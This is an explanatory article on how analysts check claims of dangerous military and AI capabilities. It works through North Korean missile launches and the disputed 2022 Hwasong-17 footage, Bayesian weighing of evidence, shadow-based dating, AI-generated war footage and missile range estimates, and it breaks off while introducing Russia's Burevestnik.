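# How outsiders check claims of dangerous military and AI capabilities, and what unchecked claims can do

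## What a display claims and how to weigh it

States and AI developers sometimes announce that they can do something dangerous, such as flying a missile past an opponent's defences or breaking into well-defended software with an AI model. They back these claims with a parade, a film, a test report or a demonstration for chosen guests, but rarely let outsiders examine the weapon or the model. Intelligence services, independent analysts, journalists and AI testers therefore judge the claims from a distance, using methods that range from measuring shadows in a video to reading seismographs. They can go wrong by believing a false claim or dismissing a true one.

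On 3 October 2026 North Korea fired a missile from near Wonsan, on its east coast, over the sea between Korea and Japan. The state news agency KCNA reported the next day that the missile had hit a target 1,000 km away and that the drill had trained troops who operate a hypersonic weapon, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it conducted intermediate-range strategic missile drill* (2026). (Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.) Kim Yo-jong, a senior party official and sister of the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, had gone further on the evening of the launch. She said the missile could change course at low altitude and used artificial intelligence, so that "there is no way to avoid this attack", according to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026).

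South Korea and Japan both reported a shorter flight than North Korea claimed. South Korea's military put it at more than 700 km and Japan's defence ministry at about 680 km, with a peak altitude of about 90 km, according to OhmyNews' *김정은, 극초음속 미사일 발사 참관... "핵전쟁 억제력 더욱 고도화*. North Korea also published the coordinates of the impact point to a hundredth of a second of arc, or about 30 cm of latitude. The point lies roughly 1,000 km from Wonsan, which matches the claimed distance, but anyone could have picked such a point from a map. State media added photographs of a missile with a cone-shaped warhead and of a control screen on which a flight path appears to dip and rise again. Kim Yo-jong also said that South Korea and Japan had lost track of the missile in flight. She offered no evidence for this and did not disclose the missile's speed, according to The Times of Israel's *North Korea says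 it tested intermediate-range, AI-assisted ballistic missile*.

The photographs don't show whether the missile flew 700 km or 1,000 km, or whether it climbed a second time. They also don't show whether anything on board deserves to be called artificial intelligence, or whether the missile would get past a defence that was firing at it.

A capability claim is a statement that a state, company or group (the claimant) can do a certain thing. A display is anything the claimant makes public to support the claim. In this case, the launch, the photographs, the coordinates and Kim Yo-jong's statement are all displays. A display is unverifiable if the audience cannot determine for itself, at the time, whether the claim is true. It is a bluff if the claimant lacks the capability.

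Displays also differ in how hard they are to fake. Cheap talk is a claim that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Kim Yo-jong's sentence about artificial intelligence is an example, since she could have said it of any missile in the arsenal. A costly signal is an act that a claimant without the capability would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Whether an act counts as one depends on the claim it is meant to support. Firing a missile in view of foreign radar is a costly signal that North Korea can send a missile several hundred kilometres, because a state without such a missile could not do it. The launch is no signal that the missile carries artificial intelligence, because a missile without it is just as easy to fire.

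### Four questions about any claim

A display invites its audience to jump from a picture to a conclusion about war. Four separate questions lie between the two:

1. Is the record authentic? That is, do the film, photographs or data come from the place and time that the claimant gives, without alteration?
2. Did the event happen as described?
3. Does the event show the capability?
4. Would the capability work reliably in real use?

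A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. Suppose a company claims that its drone can find and hit a moving lorry with no human at the controls, and publishes a film that appears to show this. Analysts may establish that the film is genuine and uncut, but an engineer out of shot could still have steered the drone by radio, in which case the event was not as the company described. If nobody steered it, the lorry may have carried a heat beacon, so that the drone did hit a moving lorry by itself but showed no ability to find one. Even if there was no beacon, the company may have filmed on a clear day, on the eleventh attempt, with nobody jamming the drone's sensors. A buyer who needs the drone to work in fog on the first attempt would then have learned very little.

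Doubt builds up along such a chain. Someone who gives each of the four answers a 90% chance of being yes, provided that the earlier answers were yes, should give all four together only about a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is the chance that this display shows a working weapon. The chance that the weapon exists may be higher, because a claimant can use misleading footage to support a claim about a real weapon. If a record turns out to be faked, the capability has to be judged on other evidence. Analysts concluded that North Korea had passed off old footage as a successful test of a long-range missile in March 2022. A later confirmed launch of the same type of missile led The Diplomat's *Did North Korea Really Fake an ICBM Test in March?* (2023) to reopen the case.

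A weapon can also be more capable than an event shows. OhmyNews suggested that North Korea may have deliberately shortened the October flight to test manoeuvres in the available sea area. The South Korean military acknowledged from the start that a longer-range missile might have flown a reduced distance. In that case, an observer who correctly put the flight at 700 km but took that distance as the missile's limit would have underestimated its range.

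The gap between what happened and what it proves also exists for AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, such as a rule that a model must score below some threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. They point out that even if inspectors confirmed the score beyond doubt, somebody would still have to show separately that a low score on that test means the danger is small.

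### How much a piece of evidence should move an observer

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: it is the first probability divided by the second. An observer starts with a prior probability, a judgement made before the display from the claimant's record, industry and past conduct, and then updates it with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

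odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior is 20%, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The claimant then releases an impressive film. If the claim is true, the probability of such a film appearing is 90%; if it is false, the probability that a bluffer would produce one is 30%. The film is therefore three times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds triple to 0.75 and the probability becomes 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. The film roughly doubles the observer's confidence, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true, and 180 of those come with a film; 800 are false, and 240 of those come with a film. True claims therefore account for 180 of the 420 films, or about 43%.

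Then a foreign radar station that the claimant does not control records a flight that fits the claim. If such a reading is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds that the claim is true rise from 0.75 to 15, which is a probability of about 94%.

The result depends heavily on the 30%. People who watch a film usually ask whether it fits the claim. They less often ask how many bluffers could have made the same film, which takes some knowledge of staging and editing to answer. If only 3% of bluffers could have made it, the ratio would be 30 and the film alone would raise the probability from 20% to 88%. The resources a display requires matter for the same reason. When a statement is easy to make and claimants with and without a capability would both gain from being believed, both will make it. Its ratio is then close to 1, and the probability stays at about 20%.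 A display that takes a lot of resources has a high ratio because few bluffers can produce it.

Nobody can look these probabilities up. An analyst who puts the bluffer's chance at 15% instead of 30% ends at 60%, and one who puts it at 60% ends at 27%. The arithmetic can't settle which analyst is right, but it shows that they disagree about how easily someone could have faked the film, which they can investigate.

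Multiplying ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one piece doesn't change the probability of seeing another. Ten photographs from one claimant are not independent, because a claimant who can stage one can easily stage nine more. If the first photograph has a ratio of 3, it raises a prior of 20% to about 43%. Given the first, the other nine are about as probable from a bluffer as from an honest claimant, so their ratio is about 1 and the observer should stay near 43%. Multiplying ten ratios of 3 would instead give about 59,000 and wrongly turn the 20% prior into near certainty. More photographs do help by giving a forger more chances to make a mistake. If analysts search all ten and find no contradiction, that result is new evidence.

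Counting news stories can lead to the same mistake. The Straits Times, the Korea Times and the Times of Israel all reported the October claims, but all drew on the same North Korean statements. Expert opinion can also depend on what the claimant said. The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026) reported that some experts suggested the missile was the Hwasong-16 Na, a hypersonic type, citing the state media's own description of a missile that changes course at low altitude. Their guess about which weapon North Korea meant may be sound, but it adds no evidence that the missile changed course.

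North Korea did not control the radar readings, but they do little to distinguish a 1,000 km flight from a 700 km one. *北, 지뢰 사과 대신 미사일 도발* (이 and 강, 2026) explained that a cone-shaped hypersonic missile can fall from its first peak and then climb again, and that part of such a flight goes undetected because the earth's surface curves away from the radar. A 1,000 km flight could therefore produce a reading of about 700 km, but a 700 km flight could do so more dependably. The ratio of the reading's probability under the 1,000 km claim to its probability under a 700 km flight is thus 1 at best, and probably somewhat less. Japan's similar figure adds little, since its sensors face the same curvature.

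Kim Yo-jong drew the opposite conclusion. *North Korea Says Enemy Loses Track of Its Missiles After First Change* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that she called the earth's curvature a "lame excuse", presented the short readings as proof of the missile's quality, and said that North Korea had seen the same thing four times. But a missile that came down after 700 km would have produced these readings too, and the repetition doesn't help her case, because four ratios of no more than 1 multiply to no more than 1. The readings do strongly support the plainer claim that North Korea launched a ballistic missile that morning.

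### Two ways of being wrong

Accepting a false claim is the error of false belief, and rejecting a true one is the error of false dismissal. Care alone cannot remove both, because an observer who demands more evidence will be fooled less often but will also dismiss more real weapons. How much evidence to demand depends on the harm each error would do. If acting on a false claim would do harm B and ignoring a true one would do harm D, acting has the lower expected harm once the claim's probability exceeds B ÷ (B + D).

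A general may have to decide whether to move air defences in response to a new missile. Leaving them in place when the missile is real might do nine times as much harm as moving them needlessly, so the general should move them if the probability that the missile is real is above 10%. The 20% prior is already high enough to act on without waiting for any film, even though the missile is probably not real. A pre-emptive strike requires a much higher probability, because striking over a bluff could start a needless war, and even 94% may be too low.

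For a regulator who hears that an AI model can break into banks, the two possible errors may be closer to equally harmful. Dismissing a true claim leaves the banks open to attack, while believing a false one imposes expensive emergency measures on them and gives the developer free advertising for a product that does less than claimed. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the claim is true. The film in the worked example would not justify the measures on its own, but the film and the sensor reading together would.

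A newspaper loses credibility when it prints a falsehood as fact and loses little by waiting a day, so its threshold for stating a claim in its own voice is high. Unlike the general, it can also report that somebody made the claim. News agencies do this routinely. When the Associated Press distributed a North Korean government photograph of a cruise missile test in October 2025, the caption, reproduced in Michigan Public's *North Korea touts missile tests as Trump visits South Korea* (2025), stated that independent journalists had no access and that the content "cannot be independently verified". This wording protects the agency from vouching for a falsehood, but it doesn't indicate how likely the claim is to be true. A reader who takes it to mean "false" risks false dismissal. In this case, South Korea's military had itself detected the firing of the cruise missiles.

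### What nobody has checked and what nobody can check

"Unverified" describes the state of the evidence on a certain date. For years, analysts could only estimate from afar whether North Korea's short-range Hwasong-11A missile could manoeuvre in flight. In late 2023, Russia began firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine. 38 North's *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea’s KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM* (2026) reports that images, video and computer simulations of the reported trajectories have since confirmed the long-standing assessment that the missile can perform manoeuvres that challenge missile defences. Anyone who had treated the earlier lack of proof as a reason for disbelief would have been wrong.

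The October claims differ in how easily they can be checked. Better-placed sensors could show whether the missile climbed a second time. The claim about artificial intelligence is harder to check, because a flight path programmed in advance can look the same from outside as one that software chose during the flight, but recovered wreckage might show which it was. The claim that there is no way to avoid the attack is unverifiable in principle. A single interception would refute it, but no number of successful flights could prove it, because it covers every defence that anyone has built or will build.

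Outsiders could verify many claims only with the claimant's help. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the claimant takes an active part. Cooperation is risky for the claimant. Inspectors who confirm that a weapon exists may also learn where it is and how to defeat it, or they might discover that the state was bluffing about its power. Both honest claimants and bluffers therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out, so a refusal alone is weak evidence either way.

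Claims to lack a capability are the hardest to verify. A state that has a capability can demonstrate it, as Harack and colleagues note, and the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. To prove that it lacks a capability, a state must show that it has no undeclared laboratory or hidden team. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI agreements in the same way. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large computing facilities follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, including in undeclared data centres.

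A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find something. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has a secret site, and that a search would find such a site 80% of the time. Finding nothing lowers the probability of a secret site to about 17%. A second, equally good and independent search lowers it to about 4%. If the second team looks in the same places with the same instruments, the figure stays near 17%. This is why Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of verification, so that a deception that defeats one layer does not automatically defeat the rest. The layers include security features in the chips, sensors outside them, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

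Inspectors can also count something that a secret programme would need. Harack and colleagues reason that if a state has a known number of advanced chips and can account for nearly all of them, little computing power remains for hidden work. Secret chip production would make the count wrong. Some doubt always remains, but states have signed treaties anyway. Testifying in 1988 on the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, US Secretary of State George Shultz said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but judged the treaty's layers of inspection good enough.

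AI developers also claim that their models lack certain capabilities, for instance when they state that a model cannot give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A single success by an outside tester would refute that claim, but a failed attempt supports it only to the extent that the tester's skill, time and access to the model would have made success likely if the model had the capability.

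## Finding out when and where footage was filmed

Analysts who doubt a claimant's footage usually start by working out where it was filmed, because the later steps depend on the location. They pick out fixed features, such as a road junction or a row of buildings, and look for the same arrangement in satellite images. Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, tries to photograph the whole world every day at a resolution of about 3 m, according to The World. At that resolution a building is visible, but a moving car is only a smudge. Researchers use these pictures to spot changes, then order a sharper image of the small area that interests them.

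Once the place is known, shadows give the time of day. Two formulas connect them:

sin(solar altitude) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

shadow length = height / tan(solar altitude)

Solar altitude is the sun's angle above the horizon. Declination is the latitude where the sun is directly overhead at noon on that date, and it is close to zero in mid-March. The hour angle is the time before or after local solar noon, converted to degrees at 15° per hour, with morning values negative.

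The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2022), a report by the group that monitored sanctions on North Korea, lists a missile launch at 09:30 on 16 March 2022 from beside Pyongyang's airport, at latitude 39.19° north. The sun's declination that morning was about −1.8°. North Korean clocks are set to a meridian well to the east, so the sun peaks at the site about 37 minutes after noon by the clock. A seasonal irregularity in the sun's apparent motion adds another 9 minutes in mid-March, which puts solar noon at about 12:46. The launch came 3 hours 16 minutes earlier, at an hour angle of −49°. The first formula gives −0.020 + 0.508 = 0.488, which is the sine of the sun's elevation, about 29°. An upright missile 26 m tall would have cast a shadow about 47 m long.

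The cosine of −49° equals the cosine of 49°, so the shadow was as long at 16:02, 3 hours 16 minutes after solar noon, as it was at 09:30. An analyst can tell the two times apart by the shadow's direction. At 09:30 the sun was in the east-southeast and the shadow pointed west-northwest, while at 16:02 the shadow pointed east-northeast. To read this direction from a film, the analyst has to know which way the camera faced, and can work that out from the landmarks.

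Shadows are much less useful for finding the date. On 24 March, the sun reached the same altitude at about 09:14, and the shadow pointed only about 5° away from where it had on 16 March. A blurred shadow on uneven ground may not show that difference. The sun also follows nearly the same path across the sky in late September as on 16 March.

Weather records can rule out some of the remaining days, and marks on the ground can narrow them further. A mark that appears in one satellite image but not in the previous one was made between the two. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2023) used burned grass beside a test stand to date a North Korean engine test to the last days of August 2022. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) inferred another engine test from burned vegetation in June 2025. But marks can be ambiguous. 38 North's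 *Possible Evidence of the Failed March 22 Missile Test* (2017) described an irregular scar 110 m across on a runway near a launch site, in an image taken six days after a reported failure. No commercial image existed from the day of the reported failure, and the analysts could not be certain what had caused the scar.

Analysts also look for edits, because shots in the same film may come from different places and times, so the date of one shot may not apply to the others. Shadows that change direction between two shots, or a sky that suddenly clears, suggest that an editor has joined footage from different times.

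### The Hwasong-17 film

A case from March 2022 involved all of these steps. North Korea had shown a huge new intercontinental ballistic missile, the Hwasong-17, at a parade in October 2020. Its older and smaller Hwasong-15 had flown once, in November 2017. On the morning of 16 March, North Korea launched a missile that exploded at an altitude of less than 20 km. A South Korean lawmaker briefed by the military said that debris rained down over Pyongyang, Shin and Smith (2022) reported in *S.Korea says N.Korea staged 'largest ICBM' fakery to recover from failed test*. North Korea made no announcement about the launch.

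On the afternoon of 24 March another missile flew successfully from the same airport. According to South Korean and Japanese figures collected in Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test* (2022), it launched at about 14:33, rose above 6,200 km and flew for about 71 minutes. It came down 1,080 km away. North Korea gave similar figures and called the missile a Hwasong-17. The next day state television broadcast a heavily edited film, about 16 minutes long, in which Kim Jong Un, wearing a leather jacket, oversees the launch of a Hwasong-17 from a 22-wheeled vehicle.

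Colin Zwirko of NK News, a Seoul-based website that covers North Korea, was the first to point out publicly that the film did not match the day it was said to show. *Doubts Raised About North Korea Missile Test* (Giacomo, 2022) quotes his conclusion that the official version was "misleading at best" and possibly "a complete fabrication". Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, where Jeffrey Lewis leads the work on East Asia, then checked the film themselves.

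Michael Duitsman, a member of the team, compared the shadows in the film with those the sun would have cast at the two launch times. Rappler reported that he wrote on Twitter that the launch vehicle's shadow matched a morning launch much better than an afternoon one. *North Korea not telling the whole truth about latest ICBM test* (Lendon and Bae, 2022) reports that a South Korean official noticed that Kim's shadow fell to the west, which also means morning. The official also noticed that the film shows sunshine, although 24 March was cloudy at the launch area.

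According to the formulas, the sun was about 45° high in the southwest at 14:34 on 24 March, the time in the UN Panel's table. A 26 m missile would have cast a shadow about 26 m long towards the northeast. At the time of the morning launch, the shadow would have been 47 m long and pointed west-northwest. The two directions are about 100° apart, so even a rough reading of the film is enough to tell which one fits.

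One drone shot in the film shows exactly where on a road the launch vehicle stood. Lewis's team found the same buildings, fields and road damage in a Planet Labs image from 16 March. The vehicle was gone, but a black burn scar remained, and its edge seemed to trace the vehicle's outline, as The World described. So a missile had already been launched from that spot eight days before the launch the film was meant to show. North Korea had also fired missiles from the airport on the mornings of 27 February and 5 March, but those launches were more than 3.5 km to the north, according to the UN Panel's coordinates. The failed launch of 16 March is the only known one that matches both the location and the time of day in the film.

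Lewis's team found no burn marks in satellite images from 24 March, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The World concluded that nothing showed a launch that day, yet South Korea and Japan had both tracked the flight. The World doesn't say what time the images were taken, and a morning image could not show a burn mark from an afternoon launch. The burn mark from 16 March had also disappeared by then, so marks at this site evidently didn't last long.

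The lift-off footage did not show the event that North Korea said it showed, but this does not prove that every shot in the film was old. Duitsman said that some of the footage came from 16 March, and the UN Panel used similar wording.

### Which missile flew on 24 March

Lewis told Lendon and Bae that if the film showed the earlier failure, the later launch had very probably involved a different missile, which North Korea wanted to hide. On this account, North Korea launched a Hwasong-15 on 24 March, probably with a light payload or none, and used pictures of the larger missile to conceal this.

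South Korea's defence ministry reached the same conclusion. In the report that Shin and Smith obtained, it told parliament that eight days were too few to find out why the first missile had failed, and that the acceleration and the timing of stage separation resembled those of a Hwasong-15. The ministry suggested that North Korea's government wanted to report a success quickly because people in Pyongyang had seen the explosion. An unnamed South Korean official added that South Korean and American analysis had found two engine nozzles on the missile, like a Hwasong-15, rather than the four of a Hwasong-17.

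Japan disagreed. Jeong's *Japanese Defense Minister* reported that the minister, Nobuo Kishi, had identified the missile as the type first seen in the October 2020 parade. After South Korea's assessment became public, the Japanese government repeated that the missile was a new type, citing its altitude and other information. The United States did not publicly take a side, although unnamed American officials told reporters that the missile was a modified Hwasong-15.

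Vann Van Diepen, a former US official who had worked on weapons proliferation, thought the Hwasong-15 theory was technically possible in 38 North's *Revisiting the Hwasong-17/15 Controversy* (2022). The Hwasong-15 had reached an altitude of only 4,475 km in 2017, so to climb above 6,200 km it would have needed a much lighter payload (one source suggested 800 kg less), a stronger booster or some of both. He also accepted that the pictures came from 16 March, but he had doubts about the reasons for such a deception.

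Van Diepen gave little weight to the short interval between the launches, because North Korea had waited only 11, 13 and 15 days after successive failures to retest another missile, the Hwasong-12. The Hwasong-15 was also not a safe choice, since it had flown only once, more than four years earlier, and a substantially modified version would have been even less certain to work. North Korea would also have expected American intelligence to identify the missile. If the deception was meant for people at home, Kim could have ignored the failure, or shown the old film and claimed a success without launching anything, since North Koreans could not check. Van Diepen called the domestic explanation unsatisfying "even if it ends up being true".

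Park Won Gon, a professor at Ewha University in Seoul, raised a different objection. Kim had posed for a photograph with the people who took part in the launch, and Park estimated that more than a thousand people would have had to join in the lie (Gallo, 2022, *North Korea Didn't Test 'Monster Missile' After All, South Korea Says*). His objection is less persuasive than Van Diepen's because a government that controls the press and punishes leaks can keep a large group quiet.

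The misdated film supports the theory that North Korea flew a Hwasong-15 and called it a Hwasong-17, but how strongly depends on how likely North Korea was to use old footage anyway. If it flew a Hwasong-15, it had to find its pictures elsewhere, so the chance of old footage was perhaps 95%. If it flew a Hwasong-17, it might still have used old footage to make a better film. Both Van Diepen and Open Nuclear Network mention this possibility, and the weather makes it more credible, since an editor who has footage of a sunny launch has little reason to prefer footage of a cloudy one. If that chance was 30%, old footage is about three times as likely under the Hwasong-15 theory, and an observer who gave the theory a 50% chance before seeing the film should raise that to about 76%. If the chance was 60%, because North Korea reuses pictures freely, the observer should raise it only to about 61%.

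The second figure became easier to defend later that year. Open Nuclear Network's *Brief on DPRK ICBM launch on 18 November 2022* (2022) noted that North Korea had used old images in several launch reports, which made it harder to tell what had flown. A failed flight on 3 November also produced a disagreement, with the missile types reversed. North Korea's pictures appeared to show a Hwasong-15 or a variant of it, while South Korea insisted that the missile was a Hwasong-17.

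On 18 November 2022 North Korea launched a missile that rose to about 6,040 km and came down about 1,000 km away after 69 minutes. Film and photographs showed a Hwasong-17 that differed from the one in the March pictures, for example in its shorter first stage. The Diplomat reported that the flight was so similar to that of 24 March that some analysts at first took this missile for a Hwasong-15 too. Once they accepted that it was a Hwasong-17, the similarity supported North Korea's account of the March launch. The Diplomat argued that analysts had studied sunlight and burn marks closely but had barely asked whether a fake made sense for North Korea, because they already expected it to lie.

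That criticism of the reasoning is fair, but 38 North's *North Korea Showcases Two Types of ICBMs In November 2022 Tests* (2022) judged that the November flight strengthened the case that the March missile was a Hwasong-17 without proving it. A lightened Hwasong-15 might have followed much the same path, and North Korea may have chosen similar paths for both flights to avoid flying over Japan.

Nobody has publicly resolved the dispute since. The UN Panel wrote in September 2022 that the March missile was "likely an upgraded Hwasong-15", and in March 2023, after the November flight, it still described North Korea's claim as false. That month, 38 North's *March 16 HS-17 ICBM Launch Highlights Deployment and Political Messages* (2023) counted a new launch as the "second—or third" success of the Hwasong-17, leaving the question open. CSIS's *Hwasong-17*, a reference page last modified in May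 2026, still lists the missile of 24 March as disputed. Van Diepen thought the US government almost certainly knew the answer, and that South Korea and Japan probably could not work it out without American data.

The film and the missile should therefore be judged separately. Shadows, weather and a burn scar are very strong evidence that North Korea misdated its lift-off footage, but they don't show what it launched eight days later. Anyone who dismissed the Hwasong-17 altogether because of the misdated footage would have been wrong by November at the latest.

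### Parade mock-ups

When footage shows a parade, the date and place are rarely in doubt, and the question is whether the weapons are real. In April 2012 North Korea paraded through Pyongyang six large missiles of an unfamiliar type, which American officials called the KN-08. Two German engineers, Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker, studied the photographs and concluded in *A Dog and Pony Show* (2012) that all six were poor mock-ups.

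Much of their evidence came from comparing the missiles with one another. The six were supposedly the same model, yet they differed in small ways. Some features belonged to liquid-fuelled missiles and others to solid-fuelled ones, a combination that made no engineering sense. The outer surface rippled like thin sheet metal, which suggested it would not survive a flight. The missiles also did not fit properly on the vehicles that carried them.

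A mock-up is weak evidence that no real missile exists. Armies have good reason to parade dummies of real weapons, since a live missile is valuable and can be dangerous to drive past a crowd. Lewis and the engineer John Schilling argued in *Real Fake Missiles* (2013) that the KN-08 models paraded a year later were more consistent and could represent a design that North Korea was really developing. North Korea never confirmed a flight of the KN-08, and the project seems to have ended by 2017. Schiller and Schmucker were right that the objects in the street were mock-ups, but in November 2017 North Korea flew the Hwasong-15, which American officials concluded could reach anywhere in the continental United States.

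Something similar happened with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch and so give less warning. North Korea spent years hinting at an intercontinental one and parading empty canisters before the Hwasong-18 appeared, according to the Arms Control Wonk podcast episode *FINALLY. North Korea's Solid ICBM*. The canisters were fake, but they indicated what North Korea was trying to build. In such a case, an observer should reject the claim that the missile is ready but consider it more likely that one is coming.

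### Footage made by AI

The analysis of the Hwasong-17 film was possible partly because North Korea was careless. John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's nonproliferation center, told The World that publishing such work shows adversaries how much they give away, and that North Korea might be "a little smarter next time". Anyone can put the shadow formula into an editing program, and a forger who generates the whole scene with AI doesn't need old footage.

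AI-generated war footage spread widely in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes. *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* (2025), by the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, reports that the three most viewed fake videos had together drawn more than 100 million views. Many of the fakes exaggerated Iran's military successes. One picture supposedly showed an Israeli F-35 fighter shot down in the desert, but the people around the aircraft were as big as the nearby vehicles, and the sand showed no sign of an impact. Such errors can expose a fake, but newer generators make fewer of them, so their absence is weak evidence that footage is real.

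Software that looks for statistical traces of AI generation has done badly outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fake and genuine media that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The test covered online media in general, and military footage may be harder to assess because it is often distant, shaky and heavily compressed.

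A fairly good detector of AI-generated video can mislead when most of the clips it examines are genuine. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 clips are generated, and the detector flags 80% of the generated clips and 20% of the genuine ones. It will flag 80 generated clips and 180 genuine ones, so a flagged clip is more likely to be genuine than generated. An analyst who rejects every flagged clip will discard a fifth of the genuine clips.

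Geolocation still helps, but on its own it can't show whether footage is real. If an analyst finds no match for a street, the street may be generated, or the analyst may not have looked in the right place. If a generator worked from a photograph of a real site, the buildings will match even though nothing happened there. The most useful comparison is therefore with records that the claimant does not control, such as a satellite image taken soon afterwards or another country's radar track. For example, a forger can add a burn scar to a video, but would have to burn the real road or break into Planet Labs' archive for the same scar to appear in its satellite images.

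A camera or AI generator can also label a file's provenance when creating it. Under the Content Credentials standard, it attaches a cryptographically signed record of how the file was made and edited. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. But the record often doesn't reach viewers. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a test by The Washington Post, used a video from OpenAI's Sora generator that carried such a record. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was not real, and they had to click into the description to find it.

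A missing label is weak evidence of forgery, because many cameras don't attach one and many platforms remove it. An intact label is stronger evidence that footage is authentic, if the claimant could not tamper with the camera's clock or signing key. A state that builds or modifies its own equipment may be able to tamper with both. It can also film a mock-up with an unmodified camera, and the label will correctly record that the footage is genuine.

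## Working out a weapon's performance from pictures and flight data

Analysts have to calculate how far a missile can fly, either from a tracked flight or from the missile's size and shape, because even genuine footage of a real missile doesn't show its range.

### Range from a steep flight

North Korea usually fires its long-range missiles almost straight up, so that they come down in the sea between Korea and Japan. When it first launched the Hwasong-15 in November 2017, it announced that the missile had climbed to 4,475 km and landed 950 km away after 53 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's *North Korea says it tested a new ICBM* (2017). The height is the most useful of these figures because outsiders can use it to work out how fast the missile was moving when its engines stopped. A missile with that speed could fly much further on a flatter path.

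The simplest calculation treats the missile as a stone thrown from the ground. As it rises it trades speed for height, and at the top of a vertical flight it has no speed left. Conservation of energy then gives the starting speed v:

v² = 2μh / (R × (R + h))

Here h is the peak height, R is the earth's radius (6,371 km) and μ measures the strength of the earth's gravity (398,600 km³/s²). A height of 4,475 km gives a speed of 7.19 km/s. The next step compares this with the speed of an imaginary satellite circling at ground level, for which Q would equal 1:

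Q = v²R/μ

sin(half the range angle) = Q / (2 − Q)

The range angle is the angle between the launch point and the impact point, measured at the earth's centre. The formula gives the largest range angle that a missile of that speed can reach.

The formula comes from the geometry of ellipses. Once its engines stop, a missile follows part of an ellipse with one focus at the earth's centre. The distances from any point on an ellipse to its two foci add to the same total, which depends on the missile's speed and equals 2R/(2 − Q). The launch and impact points are each a distance R from the earth's centre, so each is RQ/(2 − Q) from the other focus. The two points are furthest apart when that focus lies on the straight line between them. Half the length of that line is then RQ/(2 − Q), which by trigonometry equals R × sin(half the range angle).

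For the Hwasong-15, Q is 0.825 and the sine is 0.702, so half the range angle is 44.6° and the maximum range is about 9,900 km. Substituting the first formula into the other two gives a shortcut, since it leaves only h/R on the right-hand side. By this simple calculation, a missile that can climb to a height equal to the earth's radius could reach any point on earth.

Published estimates were much higher. Wright (2017), in *North Korea’s Longest Missile Test Yet*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, put the range at more than 13,000 km. 38 North's *North Korea’s Third ICBM Launch* (2017) put it at "perhaps as far as 13,000 km".

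A small difference in speed accounts for the gap. With 5% more speed, the simple formula gives about 12,600 km, over 2,500 km further. A range of 13,000 km takes 5.6% more speed, or about 0.4 km/s. A real missile gains most of this by flying a flatter path. While its engines push it straight up, gravity cancels nearly 10 m/s of the speed they add every second. On a flatter path, gravity pulls mostly across the direction of flight and cancels less, so the same fuel produces a higher final speed. Gravity cancels 0.4 km/s in about 40 seconds of vertical climb, and a large missile's engines burn for several minutes. A missile on a flatter path has also covered some of the distance by the time its engines stop. Allowing for the 950 km that the Hwasong-15 travelled horizontally adds only about 0.01 km/s.

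The flight time provides a check on the announced height. An unpowered climb to 4,475 km and the fall back take about 50 minutes, and the slower start under power adds a few more, so 53 minutes is about right. Wright made a similar check and found that the reported height fitted the flight time reported from Japan, which it would not have done if North Korea had exaggerated the height much.

But nobody outside North Korea could see how much weight the missile was carrying. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea said the Hwasong-15 could carry a "super-heavy nuclear warhead" to anywhere in the United States. 38 North calculated that the missile had carried only about 150 kg in its test, and doubted that North Korea could make a nuclear weapon that light.

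An invented example shows how much payload mass could matter. Suppose the missile's upper stage weighs 1,000 kg empty and burns 8,000 kg of propellant, with exhaust leaving at 3 km/s. The speed a stage adds is the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. With a 150 kg payload, that is 3 × ln(9,150/1,150), or 6.22 km/s. With 500 kg, it is 3 × ln(9,500/1,500), or 5.54 km/s. The heavier payload reduces the added speed by nearly 0.7 km/s, enough to cut a 13,000 km range to about 8,400 km.

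A missile's peak height shows what it can do with the payload it carried on that flight. A powerful missile with a heavy warhead can reach the same height as a weaker one carrying almost nothing, so the height of the March 2022 flight couldn't settle the Hwasong-17 dispute.

### Russia's nuclear-powered missile

Radar in several countries can detect a missile on a steep flight, but a low-flying cruise missile that circles over its owner's territory is much harder to follow. Russia says its Burevestnik ("storm petrel") cruise missile, which NATO calls Skyfall, has flown for 15 hours on the power of a small nuclear reactor. An ordinary cruise missile is a pilotless jet aircraft that comes down when its fuel runs out, but a reactor could keep one in the air for days.

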